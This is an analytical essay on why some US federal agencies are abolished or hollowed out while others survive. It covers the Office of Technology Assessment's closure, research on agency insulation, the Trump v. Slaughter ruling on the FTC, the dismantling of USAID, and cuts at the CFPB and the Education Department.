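Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, argues that Congress chose to abolish the office because it had a tiny budget, low political visibility and no constituency. The budget figures support the first reason. The office received less than 1 percent of the money for the legislative branch, yet closing it provided almost 11 percent of that year's $205.7 million cut. It also let Republicans announce that they had eliminated an entire agency. They cut far more from GAO, $75 million, but GAO was large enough to survive the cut. This is consistent with Kuipers and colleagues' finding that independent agencies with the smallest budgets face a higher risk.

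An agency with a small budget could still survive. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, was also small, but the same law gave it an extra $1.1 million and 13 more staff. Earlier in 1995 Congress had passed a law against unfunded mandates, duties that Washington imposes on states and localities without paying for them. Members could use that law to challenge a bill on the House floor only if the Budget Office estimated that the bill's cost passed a threshold. The new majority therefore needed the Budget Office to make its law work. No procedure depended on the Office of Technology Assessment, so a committee could ignore its report or act before it was finished.

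The Office of Technology Assessment was abolished while the Congressional Research Service survived because fewer members of Congress used the office. Both agencies worked only for Congress, so having a single customer does not explain the difference. Any member can ask the Research Service a question, whereas the office took its assignments mainly from committee chairs and its own board. Members who had used the office did defend it, including Republicans such as Oxley and Curt Weldon, who chaired the subcommittee on military research, but there were too few of them to save it.

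The office also had admirers outside Congress. Fazio listed the president of Lockheed Martin, the astronaut Sally Ride, several scientific societies and even the National Academy of Sciences, one of the bodies Packard had named as a replacement. But most of these admirers did not depend on the office and had much less to lose than the clientele of a typical agency, such as farmers who receive a subsidy. Their endorsements did not create the public pressure that AIP thought the office needed.

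The remaining explanation is that the office had made enemies, above all over missile defense, a priority of President Ronald Reagan's that he pursued through the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1984 the office published a background paper on using beam weapons in space to destroy missiles, written by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of trying to discredit Reagan's program and of revealing sensitive information. Experts from the program and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the paper's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by the office's director supported it, though Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

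This dispute probably hurt the office, but it is a weak explanation for the closure. Congress kept increasing the office's budget, which peaked in real terms in 1992, eight years after Carter's paper. Heritage itself praised the office's quality controls and asked for a review, not abolition. Packard, the only member to speak against the rescue in the June 21 debate, mentioned neither missile defense nor bias, though members may have had motives they did not give on the floor. CSRL (2026), an advocacy group, quotes two explanations from Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at the office. In an article written soon after the vote, Morgan blamed the office's small size in a rush to downsize. More recently, he said that prominent work on subjects like Star Wars was part of the trouble.

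On balance, the evidence favors Bimber's account. The office was an attractive target because it was small enough to eliminate completely, and it was easy to cut because few people needed its work. But the votes were so close that resentment over old reports could have made the difference. If five senators had changed sides, the Senate's decision would have gone the other way.

Other small advisory bodies face the same danger. People notice immediately when a government stops paying them a benefit or issuing them a permit, but no one can identify the mistake that an unwritten report would have prevented. That is why Fazio had to rely on disputable estimates of money saved. The Budget Office's survival suggests that an advisory body is safer when an official procedure can't go ahead without its work. The Research Service's survival suggests, less strongly, that being useful to many legislators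 instead of a few chairs also helps. An evenly split board can make the advice fairer, but it provides neither of these protections and has no control over the budget.

### Attempts at revival and the team at GAO

Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and former physicist, introduced bills to restore the office in 2001 and 2003, but neither got out of committee. The House later rejected proposals to add money for it to the legislative budget, by 164 to 248 in 2014 (io9, *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*), 179 to 223 in 2016, and 195 to 217 in 2018. Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) describes the 2018 vote as largely along party lines. In 2019 a House with a Democratic majority approved $6 million for the office, but the final budget left the money out.

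The charge of bias seems to have mattered more to these votes than to the original closure. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2004) called it the most important reason that Republicans opposed a revival. Some supporters proposed redesigning the office to address the older criticisms. In 2019, Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced nearly identical bills in the House and Senate that would have let any member request a study and allowed staff to give quick advice without the board's review. Neither bill had advanced by April 2020.

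The replacements Packard had promised were slow to appear. Congress's requests for National Academies reports rose from the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, but fell back within a few years. Packard had pointed to the Research Service's science division as an alternative, but in 1999 the Service moved most of its science analysts into other units. Its managers believed this improved its advice, while Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the office, thought it weakened the Service's coverage of science.

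GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, eventually took over part of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. The resulting study, on biometric technology for border control, appeared in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed. Between then and April 2020, GAO published 16 technology assessments, fewer than the number of major reports OTA issued in 1994 alone. In 2019 GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team of 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140. The team also audits federal science programs, so its size is not directly comparable with OTA's.

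The GAO team's growth has made it harder to argue for bringing the office back. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration carried out a study that Congress had commissioned on its need for scientific advice. The academy did not evaluate a revival, reasoning that Congress had already chosen GAO for the job. Yet as of 2020 Congress had never given GAO statutory authority to conduct technology assessments, and had instead issued instructions in reports attached to annual spending bills. The team therefore had money but no statute of its own, the reverse of the old office's position. Its main protection was its place inside a much larger agency whose audits Congress wanted to keep.

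## The Federal Trade Commission and protection from presidential firing

An evenly split board did not protect the Office of Technology Assessment from Congress, but legislators usually add such features to protect an agency from the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, had most of these features, including a rule that the president could fire its members only for specified faults. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935 and struck it down in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

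### Why legislators insulate agencies

Political scientists have two main explanations for such protection, both summarized in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004). Terry Moe argues that a coalition that passes a law today may lose the next election, and that interest groups value a policy less if they expect it to be short-lived. The coalition can make its policy more valuable to the groups that support it by making the agency harder for the next winners to control.

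Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that the House, the Senate and the president may fail to agree on a new policy even when all three prefer it to the current one, because each could later use its influence over the agency to pull the policy in its own direction. The president has the most opportunity to do this, and a promise not to is hard to believe. A detailed statute and strict procedures remove that opportunity, which makes agreement possible.

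Lewis points out a gap in both accounts, which is that a new majority can rewrite the law containing the protections meant to guard against it. He offers another reason insulated agencies might last. If presidents have little influence over an agency, its policies should stay closer to what the median member of Congress, the one at the middle of the political range, wants. That midpoint moves more slowly than the presidency does, so Congress rarely has a strong reason to end the agency.

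As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, because transportation "should be no political football". As president, he found that transport policy was incoherent and that the agencies did not answer to him. He regretted his earlier support for insulating agencies from presidential control and came to support a single department.

The FTC's 1914 statute combined the main devices for protecting an agency from the president. It put five commissioners in charge of an agency outside the cabinet departments and allowed no more than three from one party. They served staggered seven-year terms, so a new president could not replace them all at once. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a protection lawyers call removal for cause. Some other agencies can also send their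 budget requests to Congress without the White House changing them first.

### Whether insulated agencies last longer

To test whether insulation makes agencies last, Lewis used almost the same data as in his 2002 study, this time covering 423 agencies. He recorded five forms of insulation: creation by statute, exemption from the reorganization plans that presidents could then submit, exemption from normal review by the White House budget office, fixed terms for leaders, and party balance.

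He did not record whether the law limited the president's power to fire an agency's leaders. Fixed terms often, but not always, come with that protection. The data also do not include the FTC or the other commissions founded before 1946.

The 2004 model predicts an agency's lifespan, T, instead of its yearly risk of ending:

ln T = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + σz

The features and coefficients work as in the Cox model, except that e^b now multiplies the expected lifespan. The new term z is a random draw from a normal distribution, and σ sets how widely lifespans vary. The multipliers and 95 percent ranges below are calculated from Lewis's coefficients and standard errors.

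| Feature | Coefficient | Lifespan multiplied by | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Exempt from reorganization plans | 2.45 | 11.6 | 2.6 to 52 |
| Exempt from normal budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11 |
| Fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Party balance | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.4 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |

Agencies with any of the five forms of insulation tended to last longer, but the estimates vary in quality. The very large estimate for exemption from reorganization plans depends on a single termination among the exempt agencies, that of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The estimate for exemption from budget review comes from 39 agencies, including the Office of Technology Assessment, which was exempt because it belonged to Congress. Lewis estimates that an agency with this exemption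 had close to a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 20 percent for others. Party balance more than doubled the chance of lasting 50 years, although only 23 agencies had it. Fixed terms had the weakest estimated effect, raising that chance from about 25 to 35 percent, and the data are compatible with no effect.

A board or commission, taken alone, halved an agency's expected lifespan. Lewis suggests that boards are easier targets because official reports have long criticized them as slow and inefficient. Fixed terms only partly offset this. The coefficients for boards and fixed terms sum to −0.26, so a board with fixed terms but no party balance would last about a quarter less time than a similar agency with a single head and neither protection. Adding party balance brings the sum to 0.90, which implies a lifespan about two and a half times that of the single-headed agency.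 Boards therefore seem to help mainly when combined with the other two protections.

Lewis was more interested in presidents than in the agencies themselves. If insulated agencies last longer, they accumulate, and each new president takes over a government that is harder to direct than the one the previous president inherited. By his count, the number of agencies with insulating features grew throughout the period.

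His explanation for their durability is less certain than the pattern itself. He assumed that insulated agencies make policy close to the congressional median, because no one had measured policy across so many agencies. Selection could also explain part of the pattern, as it could for creation by statute, because he had no direct measure of clientele support. He did control for the type of work agencies do, and regulatory agencies lasted longer whatever their structure.

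### How independent the commissions were in practice

Devins and Lewis (2023) argued in *The Independent Agency Myth* that protections from firing had never given presidents as much trouble as both parties believed. They used surveys of federal executives from 2014 and 2020, with answers from 554 political appointees and 4,776 career officials. Response rates were 24 percent in 2014 and 11 percent in 2020.

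In 2020, executives in independent agencies rated the White House's influence over policy at 2.19 on a scale from 0 to 4, while those in ordinary executive agencies rated it at 3.05. The designers of independent agencies intended the White House to have less influence there. But both groups rated the influence of political appointees at about 3.1, and at major commissions such as the FTC the figure was about 3.4. Presidents choose those appointees, so they can get the policies they want by filling seats instead of giving orders, though this takes time. Lewis cites research showing that presidents needed about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions.

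Respondents to the 2020 survey also rated how much each agency's agenda had changed after the last presidential transition, on a scale from 0 to 3. Major commissions averaged 1.67 and executive agencies 1.95, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Devins and Lewis conclude that independence does not keep policy stable on the issues that divide the parties. But there are only about a dozen major commissions, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The average for small commissions was much lower, at 1.23, which Devins and Lewis attribute to the technical and uncontroversial work these commissions do.

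Protecting an agency from presidential interference can also weaken it through neglect, because a president has less reason to look after an agency they cannot direct. Executives in independent agencies rated the White House's efforts to give their agency what it needed at 0.83 out of 4, compared with 1.6 in executive agencies. Presidents leave seats on minor commissions empty, sometimes until too few members remain for the commission to act.

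Devins and Lewis seem to have been too relaxed in thinking that little was at stake in the Supreme Court's coming decisions on independence. If a president needs two years to win control of a commission, protection from firing covers half a presidential term.

### From Humphrey to Slaughter

The legal dispute began with *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent and described the president's power to remove executive officers in sweeping terms. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on that power to dismiss William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the FTC who had called his own agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". Roosevelt gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

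In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. It distinguished the FTC from a post office by calling the commission's work "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". The Court reasoned that the FTC helped Congress when it investigated and reported, and helped the courts when it recommended remedies in antitrust cases, but exercised no executive power of its own, so the president had no constitutional right to control its members. Within weeks the House wrote the same protection into the bill for the National Labor Relations Board, and Congress later created dozens of agencies on the FTC's model.

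Later justices doubted that description of the FTC. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the commission's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2020 it refused to extend the precedent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency with a single director. The bureau's independent budget is a separate form of insulation.

Donald Trump tested what remained of the precedent in 2025. On his first day back in office, he named a new FTC chair from among the commissioners. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two Republicans and two Democrats. In March, Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any fault, but wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

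When Trump fired the commissioners, the Senate was considering his nominee for the empty seat, whose confirmation would have given Republicans a majority. He could therefore have won control of the commission without the firings, but they let him win it sooner and removed dissenting members.

Slaughter sued and won in the district court, and the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling because the 1935 precedent concerned the same statute and the same agency. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling anyway, so Slaughter was out of office while the justices considered the case. Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials in this period, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

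### The ruling of June 29, 2026

The Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that officers who exercise that power do so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to fire them at will. Otherwise, he argued, voters would not know whom to blame for the government's actions. Roberts wrote that the First Congress had accepted this in 1789, when it debated who could remove the heads of the first departments, and that *Myers* had confirmed it.

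The majority then found that the FTC plainly exercises executive power. Under about 80 statutes, the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. The Court overruled anything that was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the precedent for 90 years when designing agencies. Roberts answered that insulating an agency from the president mostly increases Congress's power over it, and that Congress had no right to expect that power. Lewis had used much the same idea to explain why insulated agencies last.

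Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied in dissent that the Constitution never mentions a president's power to remove officers and that the founders disagreed about it. The dissenting justices considered accountability to the president, stability and impartial administration all to be constitutional values, and argued that Congress and the president should decide how to balance them. Presidents could already steer the FTC by means such as naming its chair and influencing its budget, and its priorities had shifted from one administration to the next.

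That last argument is consistent with the survey evidence, but it supports both sides. If presidents could already steer the FTC, the old rule did little harm to their authority, and its loss should change policy less than the dissenters fear. The timing of the 2025 firings supports a middle position, which is that the rule did not prevent a change of policy but would have kept two critics on the commission, with votes and access to its work.

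Sotomayor also argued that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can undo party balance by firing every member from the other party, cut fixed terms short, and reduce a commission to its chair. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that presidents now control these commissions' powers to make rules and judge disputes. Congress had granted those powers perhaps because it believed presidents would not control the commissions. Presidents could veto any attempt to take the powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to undo what it had granted by simple majority.

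### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The majority said that its reasoning did not necessarily apply to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It connected the Fed with the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that influenced monetary policy without being fully under presidential control. On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about Trump's attempt to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook for cause. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection from firing because of the Fed's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

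The dissent in *Slaughter* asked why the Constitution would exempt only agencies that influence monetary policy, and how closely the Fed must resemble the early banks to stay exempt. The majority offered no general test. Few other agencies have a similar predecessor, so the exception is of little use to someone designing a new agency.

### What still binds a president

The ruling itself covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now fire members of dozens of commissions at will, because those commissions also issue binding rules, decide cases or sue on the government's behalf.

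The Court left some room for bodies that do none of these things. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress, and said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part of the opinion containing that contrast. A body that only does studies or tests might therefore keep its leaders' protection from firing, especially if it works for Congress. But the dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence, so the limits of this exception are unclear.

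Party balance and fixed terms remain in the statutes but protect agencies much less than they once did. A president still cannot give one party more than three of the FTC's five seats, but can leave the other two empty. Commissioners are no longer guaranteed their full seven-year terms. An agency outside a department still doesn't answer to a cabinet secretary, but it is less independent of the White House than it used to be, because a 2025 executive order extended White House review of regulations to many independent agencies.

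Congress has other ways to limit presidential control, which Walker (2024) calls an "anti-removal toolkit" in *A World Without Humphrey's Executor?*. The Congressional Research Service lists several, including Senate confirmation, required procedures, and rules that a commission can act only with a quorum or a supermajority. If a president fires the opposition members of a commission with a strict quorum rule, the remaining members may be unable to act. This deters a president who wants to use the agency's powers, but not one who wants the agency to do nothing, because the firings would shut down its work without a vote in Congress. Quorum rules therefore suit an agency whose founders worry more that it will be misused than that it will be unable to act.

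Protection for ordinary staff is also uncertain. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. Gorsuch pointed to a 2026 rule that moves tens of thousands of positions into a category without the usual protection from dismissal. For an agency facing hollowing out, weaker protection for staff could matter more than the loss of protection for its leaders, since specialists are often harder to replace than commissioners.

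### Whether the findings from 1946 to 1997 still apply

The estimate for creation by statute remains the most applicable after the ruling, because a president still cannot repeal a statute alone. The estimate for exemption from reorganization plans has been obsolete since the mid-1980s, when presidents lost the power to reorganize agencies through such plans. Exemption from budget review is still legal, but the president can now dismiss many of the officials who would use it.

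The estimates for party balance and fixed terms should be heavily discounted when applied to new agencies. They come from decades in which presidents generally left commissioners in place. Presidents even treated members of the Federal Election Commission as protected, although its statute never said so. The estimates therefore reflect both convention and written law, and the Court has now rejected the legal theory behind both. If these two protections lose most of their force, a new commission may be left with only the board structure, which was associated with shorter lives in Lewis's data and with a higher risk for young agencies in the New Deal study.

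The fate of the existing commissions is harder to predict. Under Lewis's theory, they should become less durable, because their policies will now change with the president and give Congress more reason to object. But a president who can replace an agency's leaders in a day has less need to abolish it. Hostile presidents may therefore keep commissions they would once have tried to close, and use them for purposes the commissions' founders opposed.

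## USAID, closed while still in statute

Even without the *Slaughter* ruling, presidents could control the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the government's main foreign aid agency. Its administrator had no protection from firing and worked under the secretary of state's direction, so a hostile president could have kept the agency and changed what it did. In 2025 the Trump administration closed it instead, without asking Congress to repeal its statute.

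### An agency whose beneficiaries lived abroad

President John F. Kennedy ordered the State Department to set up USAID in November 1961 to carry out a foreign aid law passed that year. The agency had no statute of its own until 1998, when Congress recognized it as an "independent establishment" outside the State Department. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Status of AID*, provides that "there is within the Executive branch" an agency of that name, unless the president abolishes it through a reorganization plan that the same law allowed. President Bill Clinton kept it separate, and the power to reorganize it expired in 1999. Since then, a president has needed authorization from Congress to abolish, move or consolidate the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USAID Under the Trump Administration* (2025).

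USAID managed more than $35 billion in fiscal year 2024 and sent aid to about 130 countries, with Ukraine the largest recipient, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025). A year earlier, it had a workforce of more than 10,000, about two-thirds of it overseas, and more than 60 missions that designed and managed projects. Thousands of outside organizations carried out most of the work.

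Most of the people who depended on USAID were foreigners who could not vote in American elections. American contractors, charities and universities ran its projects, and American farmers grew crops for food aid, but these groups needed the programs more than they needed the agency. Some members of Congress proposed moving Food for Peace, which sends American crops abroad, to the Department of Agriculture. Under that plan, farmers could keep the business even if USAID disappeared.

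Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025) identifies distance as the reason USAID was an easier target than other agencies. (DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was Elon Musk's cost-cutting team.) When the Department of Agriculture laid off people working on bird flu, which was pushing up the price of eggs, Republicans in Congress objected and the department quickly moved to rehire them. Cuts to foreign aid rarely hurt American voters so directly. DOGE cut a USAID grant that had paid for tracking the screwworm, a parasitic fly that attacks cattle. Techdirt reports that the fly reached south Texas in June 2026, for the first time in decades. By then USAID had been closed for almost a year, and it is unknown whether the program would have stopped the fly.

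### The closure, January to July 2025

On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio carried out the order four days later, with exceptions that included emergency food aid and military aid to Israel and Egypt. By February 1 USAID's website was offline. On February 3 Rubio announced that he was the agency's acting administrator, and staff were told to stay away from headquarters. The administration put thousands of employees on leave and recalled staff from overseas. DOGE cut off computer access and took the sign off the building.

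On March 10 Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of USAID's programs and said the State Department would run the rest. Five days later, Congress passed a law funding most foreign aid accounts for the rest of the fiscal year at the previous year's level.

On March 18, Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, ruled that the shutdown was probably unconstitutional. He ordered DOGE to restore employees' access to email and payment systems and to stop dismantling the agency. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that most programs had already ended, so it was unclear what the order could achieve. An appeals court soon suspended the order. On March 28, nearly all of the roughly 900 remaining employees received layoff notices, according to the Global Health Council's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief from aid organizations suing the government.

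USAID stopped running aid programs on July 1. The State Department reportedly planned to hire about 720 people for the work it was taking over.

A model by Brooke Nichols, an epidemiologist at Boston University, estimates that the US aid cuts have caused more than 800,000 deaths, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* (February 2026). The figure is a projection. Such models estimate how many people lose treatment or food and how much that raises their risk of dying, so the total depends heavily on how much aid continued or came from other donors. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has more direct evidence that US cuts ended food aid for 2.4 million people in Yemen and that deaths from malnutrition rose in northern Nigeria and Somalia. This evidence makes a large death toll plausible but can't confirm a particular number.

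### The Rescissions Act and the pocket rescission

Later in July, Congress voted for the first time to cut the money. The Rescissions Act of 2025 canceled $7.9 billion in foreign aid, mostly for programs that USAID had run. Trump had asked Congress to cancel $8.3 billion. The act also took back $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which helped fund public radio and television.

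Trump's next request could succeed without a vote. The Impoundment Control Act limits the withholding of money to 45 days, but Trump sent the request on August 28, only 33 days before the money was due to expire on September 30. If Congress did nothing, the money would lapse before the administration had to release it. This is called a pocket rescission, after the pocket veto, in which a president kills a bill by leaving it unsigned once Congress has adjourned. The Congressional Research Service put the request at $4.9 billion. The aid organizations' lawsuit concerned about $4 billion of that.

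The act lets a president propose a rescission whenever he decides that money should be canceled, and it sets no deadline before the end of the fiscal year. Opponents reply that the 45 days exist so Congress can decide, and that a president who withholds money until it expires is canceling spending alone. The Global Health Council also argues that the appropriations laws required the administration to spend the full amounts, and that its duty to release the money did not end on September 30. Courts have barely addressed the president's power to withhold money. Ilya Shapiro of the conservative Manhattan Institute told the development news outlet Devex that there is "no solid jurisprudence on it" (*Fighting for billions*).

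In this case, the courts focused mainly on who could sue. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that aid organizations could not enforce the Impoundment Control Act, because Congress had given that job to the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office. Trump sent his request within hours after that ruling took effect. The organizations then sued under the appropriations laws. On September 3 Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to release $11.5 billion in expiring aid, including the money in the request, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Orders Trump Administration to Release Billions in Foreign Aid* (2025).

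The Supreme Court suspended that order on September 26, but only for the money in Trump's request. Its preliminary view was that the administration had sufficiently shown that the 1974 act blocked the lawsuit. Justice Elena Kagan noted in dissent that any money not committed by the deadline would be permanently lost. No one in Congress introduced a bill to approve the request. The money lapsed, so the pocket rescission succeeded without a final ruling on whether it was legal.

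The administration did commit nearly all of another $6.5 billion that was about to expire, mostly by having USAID sign it over to the State Department. Because the administration met the deadline, the department has up to four more years to reassign that money.

### Whether Congress's consent decided the outcome

Wake Up To Politics argues that Trump's only fully successful closures were the ones Congress supported. USAID and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting both lost money in the Rescissions Act and shut down. Most of the other agencies Trump tried to close survived in some form, because judges blocked the cuts or Congress refused to defund them.

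The Corporation for Public Broadcasting fits this explanation well. Congress created it as a private nonprofit, so its staff were not federal employees whom the administration could put on leave. It kept operating until Congress took back its funding, then closed. Congress gave it no money in the 2026 budget.

The administration had canceled most of USAID's programs by March 2025 and shut down its remaining operations on July 1, about three weeks before the Rescissions Act became law. The act took back less than a quarter of the money USAID managed in a year, and Congress had renewed most foreign aid funding in March. By September, members of Congress had introduced two bills to abolish the agency and one to protect it, but none had passed.

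The rescissions explain the fall in spending better than they explain the closure. Jessica Riedl, an economist at Brookings, found that US spending on foreign aid fell by $12 billion in 2025, close to the combined size of the two rescission packages, of which Congress had approved only the first.

Congress's failure to defend the agency helped the administration more, though Congress continued to defend foreign aid itself. In January 2026 negotiators from both chambers agreed on about $50 billion in foreign aid for the fiscal year, a cut of roughly 16 percent, and renamed or merged several major accounts, according to *US lawmakers strike $50B foreign assistance deal, surpassing Trump's plan* (Saldinger, 2026). The State Department was to continue the work, much as the Energy Department had taken over the Federal Energy Administration's duties.

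The law on foreign aid also made USAID easier to close. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 lets the president carry out most aid through whichever agency he chooses. When the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order, it cited possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs.

Congressional consent probably makes a closure harder to reverse, because a court can't order the government to spend money that Congress has taken back. But two closures are too few to show that consent makes a closure succeed. Few American voters depended on USAID, which could explain both why it was easy to close and why Congress agreed to cut its money.

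Funding from Congress also doesn't guarantee that the work continues. Eight months into the 2026 fiscal year, ProPublica found that officials were not following many of Congress's instructions on foreign aid. They had delayed spending on global health and labeled some humanitarian money "unallocated".

### An agency that still exists in law

The 1998 statute was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026. In January the Department of Justice told the court in its *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) that the administration "has not abolished USAID". It argued that the agency was still an independent establishment with some staff, and that the statute did not specify which functions or employees it had to keep. The Global Health Council responded that only Congress can abolish an agency it created, and that calling the closure a reorganization "defies belief".

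The department contrasted USAID with the Coast Guard. When Congress moved the Coast Guard into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it required the government to maintain the service as "a distinct entity" and restricted the transfer of its functions to other parts of Homeland Security. USAID's statute contained no such rule. If the courts accept this argument, a statute that merely establishes an agency will offer little protection against hollowing out. Founders would also need to specify the work the agency must do and bar anyone else from taking it over.

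In May 2026, what remained of USAID told Congress that it had up to $19.2 billion available for closing out old awards, including $2 billion in global health money, and Democrats objected (Miolene, 2026, *Congressional Opposition to Close Out Use of $19.2 Billion USAID Funds*).

The legality of the closure was still in dispute in late 2026. In 2025, a federal judge held that another group of plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the reorganization, meaning that it had not harmed them in a way that entitled them to sue. But by the end of September 2026, a judge in Washington had allowed 15 claims over the aid cuts to proceed and dismissed three, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*. The total matches the 18 claims in the Global Health Council's case, some of which challenge the closure itself. In the Maryland case, which was also continuing, the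 judge had allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to question Musk under oath, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *Judge Clears Way for Musk Deposition Over Dismantling of USAID* (2026).

### What rebuilding would take

A later president could rebuild USAID without a new founding statute. The power that the Justice Department cites for moving aid work to the State Department would also allow a successor to move it back. Several laws still assign duties to USAID, including an act on malnutrition that runs until October 2029. The Congressional Research Service notes that members of Congress could cite these laws as grounds for rebuilding the agency. The president would still need the Senate to confirm an administrator and Congress to provide enough money for staff and offices.

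Restoring USAID's ability to do its work would be harder. In May 2025 its inspector general warned Congress about the loss of specialized expertise and the risk of losing or corrupting data during the transfer to the State Department. A new administration would also have to reopen missions abroad and find partners willing to rely on the agency again. Some former contractors are suing over their terminated agreements, and in April 2026 a judge found that they had adequately alleged bad faith, according to Bloomberg Government's *USAID Contractors Can Proceed With DOGE Terminations Lawsuit* (2026). Congress could have restarted the Office of Technology Assessment with a single appropriation because its statute was never repealed, but that office had 143 people, while USAID had more than 10,000, most of them overseas.

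## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Education, reduced without being abolished

The Trump administration shut down USAID in under six months. It also tried to close the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks and other lenders, and the Department of Education. Both were still operating in the fall of 2026, but both had lost staff, and the Department had also lost much of its work. The Bureau has its own source of money, and the Department sends money to schools and students in every state, so the two cases help show how well each of those protections keeps an agency from losing staff and work.

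### The methods and how quickly a successor can undo them

The fastest method is a stop-work order. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the Bureau's acting director and told its staff to stop nearly all work. Such an order requires no vote or notice. A court can block it if it prevents work that a statute requires, and a new director can reverse it in a day if the staff are still there.

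Mass layoffs take longer to carry out and much longer to undo. Agencies must normally give employees 60 days' notice, which leaves time for a lawsuit. Congress can also forbid layoffs in a spending law. The law that ended the fall 2025 government shutdown did so until the end of January 2026. An agency that reverses layoffs quickly can often get people back. Wake Up To Politics reports that the administration rehired hundreds of workers whom DOGE had fired, including nuclear staff, after realizing it needed them. But a government that takes office several years later has to recruit and train replacements.

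It is hard to stop a president from leaving the top job vacant, because the Senate cannot make the president nominate anyone. Federal law limits how long an acting official may serve, but another can follow. When Vought's term ended on August 1, 2026, the Bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, became acting director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). A new president can usually install a different acting head at once, but getting a permanent one confirmed takes months.

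An administration can also hold back an agency's money. Congress's auditors can sue over appropriated funds, but the USAID cases made it harder for anyone else to sue. The damage is easy to repair until the appropriation expires, after which only Congress can replace the money. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health fell far behind in awarding research grants, then caught up at the end of the fiscal year and spent its full budget.

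A department can transfer its work to another department without a change in the law. The two sign an agreement under which the second does the work and the first keeps the legal responsibility. Congress can prohibit such agreements in a spending law, and a court can rule that a department has given away too much. A later secretary can cancel the agreement, but getting the staff, records and computer systems back takes longer.

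Finally, officials can halt an agency's publications. Layoffs in March 2025 left the National Center for Education Statistics, the Department's statistical office, with about three of its roughly 100 employees. Lawsuits are a weak defense because few people can prove that a missing report harmed them unless a law requires the agency to produce it. New leaders can resume publishing once they have the staff, but they cannot go back and test students for a year that was missed.

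### A budget that Congress did not have to renew

Congress created the Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, and tried to protect its funding from later majorities. The director decides how much money the Bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its earnings, up to a cap. The original cap was 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted each year for rising labor costs. Opponents in Congress therefore could not close the Bureau by leaving it out of a spending bill, as Congress had done with the Bureau of Mines.

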